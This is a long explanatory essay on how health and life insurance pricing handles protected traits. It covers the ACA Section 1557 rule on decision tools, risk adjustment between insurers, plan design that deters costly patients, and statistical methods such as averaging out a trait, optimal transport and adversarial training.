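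Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In May 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule under this section that covers "patient care decision support tools". The text is in *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024) on eCFR, the government's online code of regulations.

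The rule forbids covered organisations from discriminating through such tools. Since 1 May 2025 they have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use inputs that measure a protected trait, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. Both duties would cover the 2019 algorithm because it used age and sex. Without those inputs, only the general ban would apply, even if the algorithm's target still put Black patients at a disadvantage.

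The provision on tools covers those that support clinical decision-making. HHS's examples, listed in Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*, include tools for risk assessment, eligibility and utilisation management, which is how insurers review whether a treatment is necessary. An insurer's model for choosing care management patients would therefore probably be covered. A model that only sets premiums or accepts applicants does not support clinical decisions, so the provision does not appear to reach underwriting. National Health Law Program's *1557 Final Rule Protects Against Bias in Health Care Algorithms* notes that many health care tools fall outside the definition. HHS asked for comments on whether to cover tools that do not directly affect patient care.

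Underwriting can still fall under the rule's separate provision on health insurance, which bars covered insurers from refusing, cancelling or limiting cover because of a protected trait. The rule's preamble, in the Federal Register (2024), applies this provision to Medigap, private insurance that pays costs Medicare leaves to patients. Federal law generally lets Medigap insurers underwrite on health after a six-month enrolment period. If a company mainly provides health insurance and receives federal money, the rule covers all its operations, including Medigap policies that receive no federal money. A legally separate subsidiary can fall outside the rule, and a typical life insurer would too, because its main business is not health.

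In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the rule to the extent that they expanded sex discrimination to include gender identity. The court did not strike down the provision on decision tools, and a June 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the rest of the rule remains in force. The provision was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in mid-July 2026.

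Later that month, HHS ended disparate impact liability under Title VI, the 1964 ban on race discrimination in federally funded programmes. It will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) describes the change as limited to Title VI. But Section 1557 relies on Title VI for its ban on race discrimination and the means of enforcing it, so it is unclear whether HHS would still act against a tool for its unequal effects alone. The 2019 algorithm excluded race, and its manufacturer helped to correct it, so a regulator would struggle to show intentional discrimination.

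## Health insurance without medical underwriting

The Affordable Care Act removed medical underwriting from most of the health insurance that Americans buy for themselves. Since January 2014, insurers in this market have had to accept everyone who applies and may not charge people more for being ill. Sick customers still cost far more than healthy ones, so the federal government moves money from insurers with healthy customers to insurers with sick ones, using a formula that predicts each person's medical spending. Cost predictions now determine payments between insurers instead of customers' premiums, so errors in them harm people in a different way.

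### What an insurer may charge for

The Act's main rating rule is HHS's *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act; Health Insurance Market Rules; Rate Review* (2013). It covers policies for individuals and small employers, and lets an insurer vary a plan's premium only by family size, area, age and tobacco use. According to *Market Rating Reforms*, from the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), insurers may charge the oldest adults at most three times as much as the youngest, and tobacco users at most 1.5 times as much as other people. An older smoker can pay up to 4.5 times as much as a young non-smoker in the same area. Under this system, which economists call community rating, two non-smokers of the same age and area pay the same for a plan, even if one of them needs dialysis.

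The age limit is a compromise between actuarial fairness and solidarity. Suppose the oldest adults cost $10,000 a year, the youngest cost $2,000, and a plan has equal numbers of each. Prices that match risk would differ by a factor of five. Under the limit, the plan breaks even if it charges the oldest $9,000 and the youngest $3,000, so each young customer pays $1,000 towards the care of an older one. States may set narrower limits for age and tobacco or ban pricing by either one.

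### How money moves between insurers

If premiums ignore health, an insurer makes money on healthy customers and loses it on sick ones. Risk adjustment is meant to remove both effects. According to *Plan Selection, Enrollee Risk, and Health Spending*, each customer's risk score depends on age, sex, level of cover, months enrolled, certain prescriptions and major illnesses. Sex affects the score, although insurers may not use it to set premiums.

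Rose, Bergquist and Layton (2017), in *Computational health economics for identification of unprofitable health care enrollees*, give a simplified version of the transfer for one customer:

transfer = (customer's risk score ÷ average risk score − 1) × average cost.

Suppose two insurers share a market in which the average score is 1.0 and the average customer costs $6,000.

| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
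|---|---|---|
| Customers | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Average risk score | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Average claims | $4,800 | $9,600 |
| Transfer per customer | pays $1,200 | receives $3,600 |
| Total transfer | pays $3.6 million | receives $3.6 million |

Without the transfer, A would break even at a premium of $4,800 and B at $9,600. Customers' premiums would depend indirectly on their health, because people in similar health tend to choose similar plans. With the transfer, both insurers break even at $6,000. The real formula starts from the state's average premium, less 14% for administrative costs that don't vary with claims, and also adjusts for factors such as local costs.

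Becker's *Insurers owe $11.2B in 2025 ACA risk-adjustment charges* reports that some insurers owed $11.2 billion in risk-adjustment charges for 2025 and others received the same amount. CMS's *Summary Report on Individual and Small Group Market Risk Adjustment Transfers* (2026) puts the absolute value of the transfers at 11.0% of premiums in the individual market and 3.9% in the small-employer market. In the individual market, the quarter of insurers with the lowest claims paid an average of 13.2% of their premiums, and the quarter with the highest claims received 15.5%. The money therefore broadly goes where it should, but averages for whole insurers can hide large errors for particular kinds of patient.

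### The objective inside the formula

The federal formula is built like an underwriting model. It predicts a person's medical spending, mostly from demographic facts and diagnoses, and its error measure is squared error. It therefore estimates the expected cost of a person with given characteristics, which is also the actuarially fair premium. Under the formula, though, a sick person's insurer receives the extra money, and the sick person doesn't pay it.

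If a life insurer's model overestimates someone's risk, that person pays too much. In health insurance without medical underwriting, if the payment formula underestimates someone's spending, their premium stays the same, but their insurer loses money on them and has a reason to prefer that they choose another company.

One way to address underspending on some patients, such as the Black patients in the 2019 study, is to raise their predicted spending in a payment formula. Without medical underwriting, this would make them more attractive to insurers and wouldn't raise their premiums relative to anyone else's. *Fair Regression for Health Care Spending* (Zink and Rose, 2019) cites an earlier study that made this kind of correction by moving money to underpaid groups in the training data. Such a correction doesn't guarantee better care, because an insurer could keep the money.

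The formula also has to specify which year's diagnoses count. The American formula uses diagnoses from the same year as the spending, whereas the German and Dutch formulas use the previous year's, according to *Very high and low residual spenders in private health insurance markets*. Using same-year diagnoses compensates an insurer promptly when a customer falls ill. Either method rewards an insurer for recording more diagnoses. CMS warns that changes in risk scores can reflect coding practices as well as changes in people's health.

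### Deterring customers through plan design

An insurer that must accept everyone can still design a plan that some people won't want. According to *Scope and Incentives for Risk Selection in Health Insurance Markets* (van Kleef, Reuser and colleagues, 2024), it can leave out the hospitals or doctors that people with a particular illness prefer, charge high copayments for their drugs, or make them wait for authorisation. Insurers use the same tools to control costs, which makes it hard for a regulator to tell the two motives apart.

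Geruso, Layton and Prinz (2017), in *Screening in Contract Design*, separated them by comparing the revenue an insurer would have received with actual costs for people taking each class of drug. They calculated that revenue by applying the government's payment rules to each person in a large sample of health claims.

For most drug classes, the revenue an insurer received for a patient nearly matched the patient's cost. A patient taking a vasodilator for angina cost about $24,000 a year and brought in about $25,000. But patients taking biological response modifiers, which include the multiple sclerosis drug Copaxone, on average cost $61,000 and brought in $47,000, so an insurer lost $14,000 on each.

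Geruso and colleagues then looked at how every plan on the Marketplaces, the exchanges that the Act created, covered each class of drug in 2015. They compared these plans with those of large employers that pay their own workers' claims and have no similar reason to deter anyone. In the 5% of classes where insurers had the strongest incentive to deter patients, Marketplace plans were about 30 percentage points more likely to restrict access by putting the drugs on the most expensive tier, requiring prior authorisation or leaving them out. This estimate adjusts for how the same plans covered other drugs and how employers covered the same drugs, so neither drug prices nor generally stricter coverage in Marketplace plans explains it.

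Two further results support the view that insurers were deterring patients. Plans restricted even cheap drugs when the people who took them were unprofitable, and the pattern was strongest for the most popular drugs in an unprofitable class, the ones customers are most likely to look up. These restrictions could leave someone taking a drug such as Copaxone paying more than $1,000 a month under a typical mid-level plan until they reached the annual out-of-pocket limit, which was $6,850 in 2016.

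Geruso and colleagues stress that no single insurer can fix this. If only one plan covered multiple sclerosis drugs generously, patients would move to it and it would lose $14,000 on each. The evidence on doctors and hospitals is more limited. Geruso and colleagues cite work by the economist Mark Shepard on whether plans in an earlier Massachusetts exchange included expensive "star" hospitals.

Rose and colleagues tested whether a profit-seeking insurer could use machine learning to find unprofitable customers. They combined 15 candidate models into one, using records from 2 million people and 239 prescription variables. The combined model explained 4.6% of the variation in profit between customers. This is low, but health spending is hard to predict and the payment formula is meant to remove predictable differences in profit. A single penalised regression did almost as well as the combined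 model, and just ten variables kept about three-quarters of its accuracy. An insurer therefore wouldn't need advanced AI to find unprofitable customers. Many drug classes were similarly informative, so a regulator couldn't solve the problem by protecting a short list of drugs.

Both studies used an early version of the formula. CMS added prescription categories to the adult formula starting in 2018, which should have reduced some of these errors.

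### Adding a fairness constraint to the formula

Another remedy, besides improving the formula's average accuracy, is to change what it optimises. Zink and Rose did this, focusing on people with mental health or substance use disorders, for whom existing formulas underpay insurers.

They took 100,000 Americans with private insurance and used age, sex and 62 categories of diagnosis from 2015 to predict spending in 2016. Ordinary regression chooses the weights on these inputs that make the sum of squared errors as small as possible. One of their alternatives adds a condition:

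minimise Σ (spending − prediction)²,
subject to average prediction = average spending within the group.

They didn't use demographic parity, which would have required the group to have the same average prediction as everyone else. People with these disorders cost $11,520 a year on average, compared with $5,880 for others, so equal payments would make the problem worse.

A softer approach adds a penalty to the sum of squared errors. The penalty can grow with the group's average underpayment or with the gap between the group's errors and everyone else's. The table gives results for people Zink and Rose left out of the fitting.

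| Method | Variation in spending explained (R²) | Underpayment for the group | Overpayment for others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 12.9% | $1,872 | $293 |
| Penalty on the gap in errors | 12.8% | $1,208 | $188 |
| Penalty on the underpayment | 12.5% | $232 | $34 |
| Constraint | 12.4% | $46 | $4 |

The constraint removed 98% of the underpayment and lowered R² by half a percentage point, which looks worthwhile. Overall fit also matters less here than in most prediction problems, because an insurer can't exploit random errors, only errors it can foresee for a recognisable group.

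Correcting a group's average payment doesn't correct the payment for each member. In the sample, 13.8% of people had a diagnosis of mental illness or a substance use disorder, but only 2.6% had one that the formula's categories count. The formula can therefore raise the group's average mainly by paying much more for the few diagnoses it counts, and the weight on schizophrenia rose by 180%. If the whole correction were applied to those diagnoses, an insurer would receive about $9,700 more for each person who had one and nothing extra for people with uncounted diagnoses. An insurer that could tell the two groups apart would still gain by deterring people with uncounted diagnoses. Adding more diagnoses to the formula would address this directly, but it would also give insurers and doctors more reason to record them.

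The constraint could also make the formula predict spending less accurately than using the average for everyone, as it did in simulated samples of 1,000 people where the regression had the wrong form. A moderate penalty was safer, but too large a penalty led to overpayment for the group and sharply reduced the formula's accuracy.

Someone also has to choose the groups, and Zink and Rose worry that large groups with well-funded advocates would get attention while others went unnoticed. A follow-up, *Identifying Undercompensated Groups Defined By Multiple Attributes in Risk Adjustment* (2021), used machine learning to search for overlooked groups. It found that the Marketplace formula underpaid for several previously unidentified groups with more than one chronic condition and tended to overpay for people with no chronic conditions. The errors were larger for groups defined by several characteristics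 than for groups defined by one. The study found no complex groups with consistent errors under the Medicare formula.

CMS has corrected the formula for particular groups by adjusting its multipliers. For 2025 it recalibrated the multipliers for American Indian and Alaska Native customers in plans with little or no cost sharing, because the formula had underpredicted their spending.

### The Dutch system

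In the Netherlands, private insurers also provide basic health insurance and must accept every applicant. The table draws on van Kleef and colleagues' comparison of nine health insurance systems.

| | Netherlands | US Marketplaces |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to buy cover | Yes | No federal penalty, though some states have one |
| Adult premiums within a plan | The same for everyone | Vary by age, area and tobacco use |
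| Funding | About half from income-related contributions | Mainly premiums, with subsidies for people on low incomes |
| Cost sharing | Optional extra deductible of up to €500 a year | From almost nothing to 40% of costs |
| Choice of doctors and hospitals | Insurers have wide freedom | Insurers have wide freedom |

The Dutch system goes further towards solidarity, since a 20-year-old and a 60-year-old pay the same. It still needs a formula that predicts spending, and insurers still have ways to select customers. They can set their own terms for supplementary cover, and almost everyone who has it buys the basic plan from the same company. An insurer can therefore make its supplementary plan unattractive to people with costly illnesses and expect them to take their basic cover elsewhere too.

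Belgian law fixes the benefits, the cost sharing and the choice of providers, so insurers cannot use plan design to select customers. This also leaves them few ways to make care more efficient. Dutch researchers have instead tried to improve the formula. A study that Zink and Rose cite applied a partial version of the averaging constraint to Dutch data and reduced the underpayment for selected groups.

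### Do healthy people leave?

The standard objection to community rating is adverse selection, in which healthy people decline to buy insurance. The Netherlands requires people to buy it, but in the United States they can decline. Risk adjustment protects insurers that attract sick customers, though it may also make leaving more attractive to healthy ones. In the example above, insurer A's customers cost $4,800 on average, and the transfer raises its break-even premium to $6,000.

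Early experience was consistent with the objection. The Act penalized people without insurance, but the penalty started at $95 in 2014, reached only $695 by 2016, and was less than the price of the cheapest plans. *Personalizing solidarity* reports that the people who enrolled in those years were disproportionately old, sick and expensive to insure. By 2016 premiums were rising and insurers were leaving the market. Cuts to a federal scheme that shared insurers' early losses also contributed, so these problems can't be attributed to community rating alone.

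The penalty ended in 2019, and the premium spiral that the objection predicts did not follow. Average premiums in the individual market rose 1.2% that year, then fell 3.0% in 2020 and 0.5% in 2021. The share of customers with at least one of the formula's illness categories was 22.9% in 2019 and 22.7% in 2020. CMS's series starts in 2019, so it can't show whether healthy people left as soon as the penalty ended, but the share would have risen in 2020 if they had kept leaving.

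Subsidies are the most likely explanation. A Marketplace customer's tax credit depends on income and rises with the price of insurance, so people who receive one are largely protected when premiums go up. Congress increased the credits in 2021. By 2023 the share of customers with an illness category had fallen from 24.1% to 21.8%, as one would expect if cheaper cover had drawn in healthier people. The share then rose to 23.4% in 2025. These figures are weak evidence at best, because coding practices changed over the period and many people who lost Medicaid, the public scheme for people on low incomes, moved into the market starting in 2023.

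The comparison therefore supports the claim that a community-rated market can survive without a penalty if the government pays much of the premium. This claim is narrower than those either side usually makes, and the comparison provides little evidence about unsubsidised markets.

A better test is under way, because the larger credits ran out at the end of 2025. CMS published its data on 2025 in June 2026, so comparable figures for 2026 will probably appear in mid-2027. Other changes may affect them. In July 2026 a federal judge paused an expansion of bare-bones "catastrophic" plans (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *Judge stays Trump administration policies set to shrink ACA marketplaces*). In October CMS proposed stricter checks on the income and residency of people who claim subsidies, and more than 300,000 people a year would be expected to leave (Halleman, 2026, *CMS proposes heightened standards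 for ACA financial assistance*). People who feel well have less reason to complete extra paperwork, so those who leave may be healthier than those who stay.

### Where insurers still underwrite health

Healthy people who leave the community-rated market can often buy a short-term plan. Insurers designed these plans for temporary gaps in cover, such as the time between jobs, and the Act's rules don't apply to them. *Examining Short-Term Limited-Duration Health Plans* (Long, Lee and Cervantes, 2025), from the American health policy research organisation KFF, reviewed about 200 such plans from nine large insurers in the 36 states where they were available.

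The insurers typically rejected pregnant women and people with conditions such as cancer, diabetes, heart disease, depression or obesity. In ten large cities, the cheapest short-term plan cost a 40-year-old woman 6% to 19% more than a man of the same age. Age affected the price more than sex did. In Phoenix, the cheapest short-term plan cost a 60-year-old man 311% more than a 40-year-old man, while the cheapest bronze plan, the lowest standard level of Marketplace cover, cost him 112% more.

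The insurer can also assess a customer's health after they fall ill. When a customer is diagnosed with cancer during the contract, the insurer can refuse to pay for treatment if earlier symptoms should have sent a sensible person to a doctor. The model for these decisions can be as simple as a list of conditions. Such a list predicts cost crudely, but the insurer needs less precision when it can also exclude existing illnesses, cap what it pays and let the contract end.

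The lowest premiums for short-term plans were often two-thirds or less of the cheapest unsubsidised bronze premium, though tax credits removed much of that advantage for most Marketplace customers. If the larger credits made community-rated plans affordable for healthy people, the end of those credits should make short-term plans more attractive. Each healthy person who switches raises the average cost of covering those who remain.

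Regulation of short-term plans has changed with the party in power. The Biden administration limited how long the plans could last, and in August 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not prioritise enforcing those limits. UnitedHealthcare then began selling a version that lasts longer than federal rules permit, according to KFF's *As ACA Deadline Approaches, Some Price-Sensitive Consumers May Consider Switching*. The administration was expected to issue a revised rule in 2026, according to NAIC's *Short-Term Limited-Duration Health Plans*. Five states ban the plans, and nobody sells them in nine others and Washington, D.C., because of stricter rules. The plans can still refuse or restrict cover for existing conditions, according to KFF's *Examining Short-Term Limited-Duration Health Plans in 2026* (2026).

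Insurers also underwrite late applications for Medigap. Another way for small employers to avoid community rating is to pay their workers' medical bills themselves and buy stop-loss insurance, which covers claims above a threshold. The federal rating rules apply to ordinary small-group policies but not to stop-loss insurance, so a stop-loss insurer can base its price on the workforce's health.

The natural target for a stop-loss model is the part of each worker's claims above the threshold. Suppose the threshold is $50,000 and a firm has 20 workers. Nineteen have no realistic chance of exceeding it, and one has a 20% chance of a $150,000 claim. The insurer's expected cost is 20% of $100,000, or $20,000, all from one person. A model that predicted total spending well on average could still price this firm badly, so the insurer has a strong reason to look for signs of rare, expensive illness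 in prescription or claims records.

For a firm with healthy workers, this arrangement can cost less than a community-rated policy. If a worker later develops an expensive illness and the stop-loss insurer raises its price, the firm can switch to an ordinary small-group policy at the standard premium, because insurers in that market must accept the firm.

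## A price formula that averages out the protected trait

Premiums in the American Marketplaces depend on only a few permitted facts, so a model has little from which to infer race or health. Life insurers, and health insurers that still underwrite, use many more. If they dropped every variable that correlates with a protected trait, they could hardly price by risk at all. *Discrimination-free insurance pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) gives a formula that keeps a variable such as smoking or diabetes in the model and removes only what it reveals about the trait. To use the formula, an insurer has to know its customers' protected traits when it builds the model, and average prices can still differ between groups.

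### Fixed weights in place of inferred ones

The insurer first fits its cost model with the trait included. The result is m(x,d), the expected cost of a person with permitted characteristics x who belongs to group d. The insurer then averages over the groups, weighting each one by its share of all customers:

h(x) = Σ_d m(x,d) · P(d).

The blind price weights the groups by their shares among people with the same x, so its weights change with x, while h(x) uses the same weights for everybody. The insurer needs only x to quote a price, so applicants don't have to state their race or sex.

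In the earlier example, groups A and B each make up half of the customers. For X = 0 the formula gives 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 200 = 150, and for X = 1 it gives 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 400 = 300. Moving from X = 0 to X = 1 doubles the price, as it doubles the expected cost within each group. Under the blind prices of 120 and 360, the same move tripled the price.

These prices bring in 225 a person on average, while claims cost 240. The shortfall arises because members of B, who cost more, are also more likely to have X = 1, and the effects of B and X on claims multiply. If belonging to B added a fixed amount to claims instead, there would be no shortfall. To break even, the insurer multiplies both prices by 16/15, which gives 160 and 320.

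| Price | X = 0 | X = 1 | Average for A | Average for B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait used openly | 100 or 200 | 200 or 400 | 120 | 360 | 240 |
| Blind | 120 | 360 | 168 | 312 | 144 |
| Averaged, before scaling | 150 | 300 | 180 | 270 | 90 |
| Averaged, after scaling | 160 | 320 | 192 | 288 | 96 |

The gap between the groups shrinks but doesn't close, because more members of B have X = 1 and X really does raise costs.

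An insurer can also make up the shortfall by adding 15 to everyone's price, although a flat adjustment can push some prices below zero when the formula brings in too much. Or it could change the weights. Counting B as 60% of customers instead of 50% also gives 160 and 320. When there are many groups, Lindholm and colleagues choose the weights closest to the real mix among all those that leave no shortfall or surplus.

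They acknowledge that the economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor proposed essentially the same procedure in 2011, without a correction for the shortfall. The formula also matches one that Chen and Vigna proposed for life insurance in 2017. Some European life insurers had blended men's and women's life tables into one, and Chen and Vigna objected that the resulting premiums did not add up to the total that insurers would have collected using separate tables.

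The formula keeps a variable's effect on price to the extent that the variable still predicts claims once the protected trait is known. Diabetes does, so it still affects the price. A person's native language may indicate their ethnicity but has little effect of its own on claims, so the formula would give speakers of different languages nearly the same price.

The formula treats a parent's Huntington's disease the same way it treats native language. In the earlier illustration, the blind price on a $100,000 life policy was $22,000 for an applicant with an affected parent, because half of such applicants carry the gene. If 1 person in 10,000 carries it, the formula gives that applicant a price of 0.9999 × $4,000 + 0.0001 × $40,000, or about $4,004. Applying the formula would therefore extend a ban on using genetic test results to what an insurer infers from a parent's diagnosis. All customers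 would share the cost of the carriers' extra claims. But the insurer would need claims records for people whose genetic status it knew, and it can't require tests to get them.

### A simulated health insurer

Lindholm and colleagues illustrate the formula with invented health insurance data. In a small example with 589 years of cover, women make up 85% of smokers and 30% of non-smokers, and women claim more often than men. The blind model predicts 22.9 claims a year per 100 smokers and 17.6 per 100 non-smokers, while the averaging formula gives 20.0 and 18.4. Most of the apparent effect of smoking was therefore due to sex.

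In a larger example, they simulated 100,000 policyholders, 45% of them women. Childbirth costs affect only women aged 20 to 40. Cancer costs are higher for smokers and for women, and the remaining costs rise with age. Most smokers are again women (80%), and the other assumptions imply that 30% of non-smokers are women.

They then trained neural networks on these data as an insurer would. Without data on sex, the networks charged young smokers more for childbirth than young non-smokers, although smoking has no effect on childbirth costs in the simulation. A blind price charges smokers aged 20 to 40 for 80% of a woman's expected childbirth costs and non-smokers of the same age for 30%. The formula charges both groups for 45%, and smokers still pay more for cancer.

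The averaged prices fell short of expected claims by only 0.2%, and raising the weight on women from 45.05% to 45.64% closed the gap. Lindholm and colleagues also tried a cruder model that could not represent the age limits on childbirth. Its prices were inaccurate, but smoking no longer acted as a stand-in for sex. An insurer still needs a good cost model, because the formula removes proxy effects but does not make prices more accurate.

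The formula can raise the price for smokers, as it did when the simulation made 80% of them men. Men cost less to insure, and smoking was a sign that a customer was probably a man, so the blind price understated the cost of smoking.

### Long-term care cover and race

In *Fair Pricing in Long-Term Insurance*, Lim, Xu and Zhou (2026) applied the formula to data from the US Health and Retirement Study, which has interviewed Americans aged 50 and over every two years since 1992. They used the interviews from 1998 to 2020 to estimate how likely a person was to become disabled, to recover, and to die. They counted people as disabled if they had trouble with at least two of six daily activities or showed cognitive impairment, a definition similar to the one in commercial policies.

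They then priced a simple long-term care policy for people aged 50 to 80. The customer pays one premium at the start and receives $1 for every year of disability. As an underwriter would, they excluded people who were already disabled or reported diabetes, a stroke, or serious heart or lung disease. The permitted inputs included education, income, wealth, smoking and self-rated health.

For policies longer than one year, averaging the yearly rates gives a different price from averaging the final premiums. Suppose members of one group die at 1% a year and members of an equally large group at 3%. Over 20 years, 18.1% of the first group and 45.1% of the second die, an average of 31.6%. Averaging the rates first gives 2% a year and a 20-year risk of 33.0%. On a $100,000 policy, the expected claims differ by about $1,350. Lim and colleagues averaged the rates so that they could use one set of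 adjusted rates for any product.

They compared a price that used race, a blind price and the averaged price. Race was the third most important predictor, after age and years of education, mostly because it helped to predict who became disabled. With race included, Black customers and those of other races paid clearly more than White customers. The blind price narrowed the gap, and the averaged price narrowed it further but did not close it. Averaging mainly reduced the gap between Black and White customers and hardly changed the gap between White customers and those of other races.

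Lim and colleagues show the gaps as curves, without dollar figures, so it is hard to say how much the formula narrowed them. They attribute the remaining gap to the other inputs. That describes the model correctly, but those inputs include education and wealth, which differ between racial groups partly because of past discrimination. Lim and colleagues also kept sex and Hispanic ethnicity as ordinary rating factors, which many insurers could not do. The remaining gap therefore depends on which inputs they chose to treat as legitimate.

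### Why removing a proxy effect is not the same as closing a gap

The formula can widen the price gap between groups, so it is not a mild form of demographic parity, although it narrowed the gap in both the two-group example and the long-term care study. Suppose the groups in the example swap costs, so that members of A cost 200 or 400 and members of B cost 100 or 200, while 80% of the people with X = 1 still belong to B. The blind prices are then 180 and 240, and B pays 36 more than A on average. The averaged prices, after scaling, are 140 and 280, and B pays 84 more on average, even though its members now cost less than members of A.

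The blind price used X = 1 as a sign that a customer probably belonged to the cheaper group, which hid part of the cost of X itself that averaging reveals. Someone who wants equal average prices would prefer the blind price here, while someone who wants the price of X to reflect only X would prefer the averaged one.

*What is fair?* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2024) makes the distinction precise by comparing two insurers. Their customers have the same mix of traits, the same mix of permitted characteristics, and the same expected cost for each combination. The insurers differ only in how often each trait occurs with each characteristic. A pricing method avoids proxy discrimination if both insurers would charge the same person the same price. In the original example, the blind prices are 120 and 360. If X were equally common in both groups, they would be 150 and 300, so the blind price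 fails this test. The averaging formula gives 150 and 300 in both cases. Scaling to break even then raises the first insurer's prices, but by the same proportion for everyone.

This definition does not refer to the average price for each group. Lindholm and colleagues prove that a price can avoid proxy discrimination without meeting demographic parity, and that a price can meet demographic parity and still discriminate by proxy. In their example of the second case, the cost depends on one permitted variable, X₁, and on the trait. A second permitted variable, X₂, has no effect of its own, but X₁, X₂ and the trait are all correlated. The blind price is X₁ − X₂, which includes X₂ only because X₂ helps to reveal the trait. This is proxy discrimination, yet the price is statistically independent of the trait, so an auditor who compared groups would find no disparity.

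### Forcing prices to match across groups

An insurer that wants demographic parity can use optimal transport, a mathematical method for turning one distribution into another with as little change as possible. To apply it to finished prices, the insurer finds each customer's price rank within their own group, then charges the average of the groups' prices at that rank, weighted by group size. Suppose the customer at the 90th percentile of group A pays 300 and the one at the 90th percentile of group B pays 400. If the groups are equally large, both now pay 350. MassMutual's ranking of applicants within each sex follows the same principle.

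The drawback is that two people with the same starting price can end up paying different amounts. Suppose a starting price of 300 is the 90th percentile in group A but the 70th in group B, and the 70th percentile in A is 220. The customer in A pays 350, as before. The customer in B pays the average of 220 and 300, which is 260. They have the same risk factors and differ only in their group, so the insurer is now using the trait openly. It also has to know each applicant's group when it quotes, which the averaging formula doesn't require.

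Optimal transport can also adjust the inputs before training, so that each group ends up with the same distribution of body measurements, for example. Sometimes this makes sense. Men and women naturally have different waist-to-hip ratios, and a ratio measured against the norm for one's own sex may be a better sign of health than the raw figure. An income adjusted for race is harder to interpret. Lindholm and colleagues add that the adjustment depends on each insurer's customers, so every insurer would transform the same facts differently, which would be difficult to explain or regulate.

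Adversarial training builds the constraint into the model. One part of a neural network compresses the applicant's data into a summary, a second predicts claims from that summary, and a third, the adversary, predicts the trait from it. Training rewards the network for predicting claims well and penalises it when the adversary predicts the trait well. If the adversary does no better than chance, prices based on the summary can't differ systematically between groups. In the two-group example, where X is the only variable, the network would have to discard X and charge everyone 240. With more variables, it can keep whatever is unrelated to the trait. The insurer sets the size of the penalty, and Lim and colleagues warn that full parity often reduces accuracy by an unacceptable amount.

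Lim and colleagues describe how to adapt both methods to long-term policies but did not test the adapted versions. These versions achieve parity among people who buy at the same age. If one group tends to buy later, its average premium can still differ, because Lim and colleagues thought it would be unfair to alter people's ages as well.

### Causal readings of the formula

The averaging formula also has a causal interpretation. Suppose the trait affects both the permitted variables and claims, the permitted variables affect claims, and no other factor affects both the permitted variables and claims. Then h(x) is the average claim if everyone's permitted variables were set to x while their sex or race stayed the same. For smoking, the difference in h between smokers and non-smokers is the effect of smoking itself, separated from the fact that smokers are more often women.

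The condition that no other factor matters is hard to meet. Poverty, for example, may cause both bad credit and early death. If an insurer averages race out of a model without good data on income, credit history will still stand in for poverty, which is more common in some racial groups. Lindholm and colleagues accept that unmeasured factors always exist in insurance, and base the formula on statistical association instead. The formula then requires no causal claim, but the insurer can't say that the price measures how credit history affects health.

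Kusner and colleagues proposed a causal standard, counterfactual fairness, in 2017. A decision meets it if the decision would have been the same had the person's trait been different. The result depends on what else would have changed with the trait. If a Black applicant had been White, her income and neighbourhood might have differed too. A strict counterfactual standard would keep the part of her income and neighbourhood that results from race out of her price, whereas the averaging formula lets her price depend on that part too.

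The disagreement is about which consequences of a trait a person should have to pay for, and statistics can't settle it. Lim and colleagues report that Araiza Iturria, Hardy and Marriott (2024) used a causal framework to identify where the averaging formula would be socially acceptable and where it would be inappropriate. Côté, Côté and Charpentier (2025) used causal graphs to sort pricing methods by the kind of fairness each enforces.

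### Where the trait data would come from

The most common objection to the formula is that an insurer must know its customers' race, religion or sexual orientation to remove the influence of these traits, and many insurers don't record them. Lindholm and colleagues concede that customers may find questions about these traits intrusive and irrelevant, that some will answer untruthfully, and that collecting the data might face a legal challenge. The problem is smaller for sex, which insurers usually know.

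The insurer uses the trait only to build the model, so it needs the data for a sample of customers rather than everyone who asks for a quote. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022), by the same researchers, describes a single neural network that learns to predict both claims and the trait, even when the insurer knows the trait for only some policies.

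Another way to get this price is to reweight the records. Each customer's weight is their group's overall share divided by the group's share among people with the same permitted characteristics. In the two-group example, a member of A with X = 1 has a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and a member of B with X = 1 has a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The weighted average claim at X = 1 is then 300, the same as the formula gives. The insurer can fit an ordinary model to the weighted data, but if the sample is unrepresentative, the weights will be wrong and may introduce a new bias.

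*Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) considers data deliberately altered to protect customers' privacy. A simple example shows why pricing with such data can work. Suppose each customer's recorded group has an 80% chance of being correct, so no single record proves which group a customer belongs to. Of 100 customers with X = 1, 20 belong to A, but 32 are recorded as A. Those recorded as A cost 300 on average, and those recorded as B cost 388.

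The insurer knows the error rate, so it can calculate the true group sizes from the recorded ones. If a is the true number of people in A, then 0.8a + 0.2(100 − a) = 32, which gives a = 20. Total claims are 9,600 for people recorded as A and 26,400 for those recorded as B. The same method gives totals of 4,000 for the real members of A and 32,000 for those of B, or 200 and 400 per person, which are the true costs. In practice the alteration adds noise, so the insurer needs more customers for the same precision, and small groups lose the most precision.

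### Whose mix sets the weights

The weights are arbitrary, as critics can point out, because the formula removes proxy effects with any fixed set of them. But the choice matters less when the trait multiplies everyone's costs by the same factor. In the two-group example, every choice of weights gives prices of 160 and 320 once the insurer scales prices to break even.

The choice of weights matters when the trait affects some customers more than others. In the simulated health insurer, the weight on women determines how much of the cost of childbirth each person aged 20 to 40 pays. With a weight of 45%, they pay 45% of a woman's expected cost, and with a weight of 100%, every young man would pay the full amount. The customers' actual mix is a sensible default, and the causal reading supports it. But insurers with different customers would then charge the same person differently, so a regulator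 seeking consistency could require them all to use the whole population's mix.

The formula also requires a cost for every combination of trait and characteristics, and some combinations don't exist. Lindholm and colleagues give the example of a degree from a women's college, which no men hold. Nearly all carriers of the Huntington's gene have an affected parent, so there is little evidence about carriers without one. The insurer has to drop such a variable, put all the weight on the group that exists, or assume the trait has the same effect there as elsewhere.

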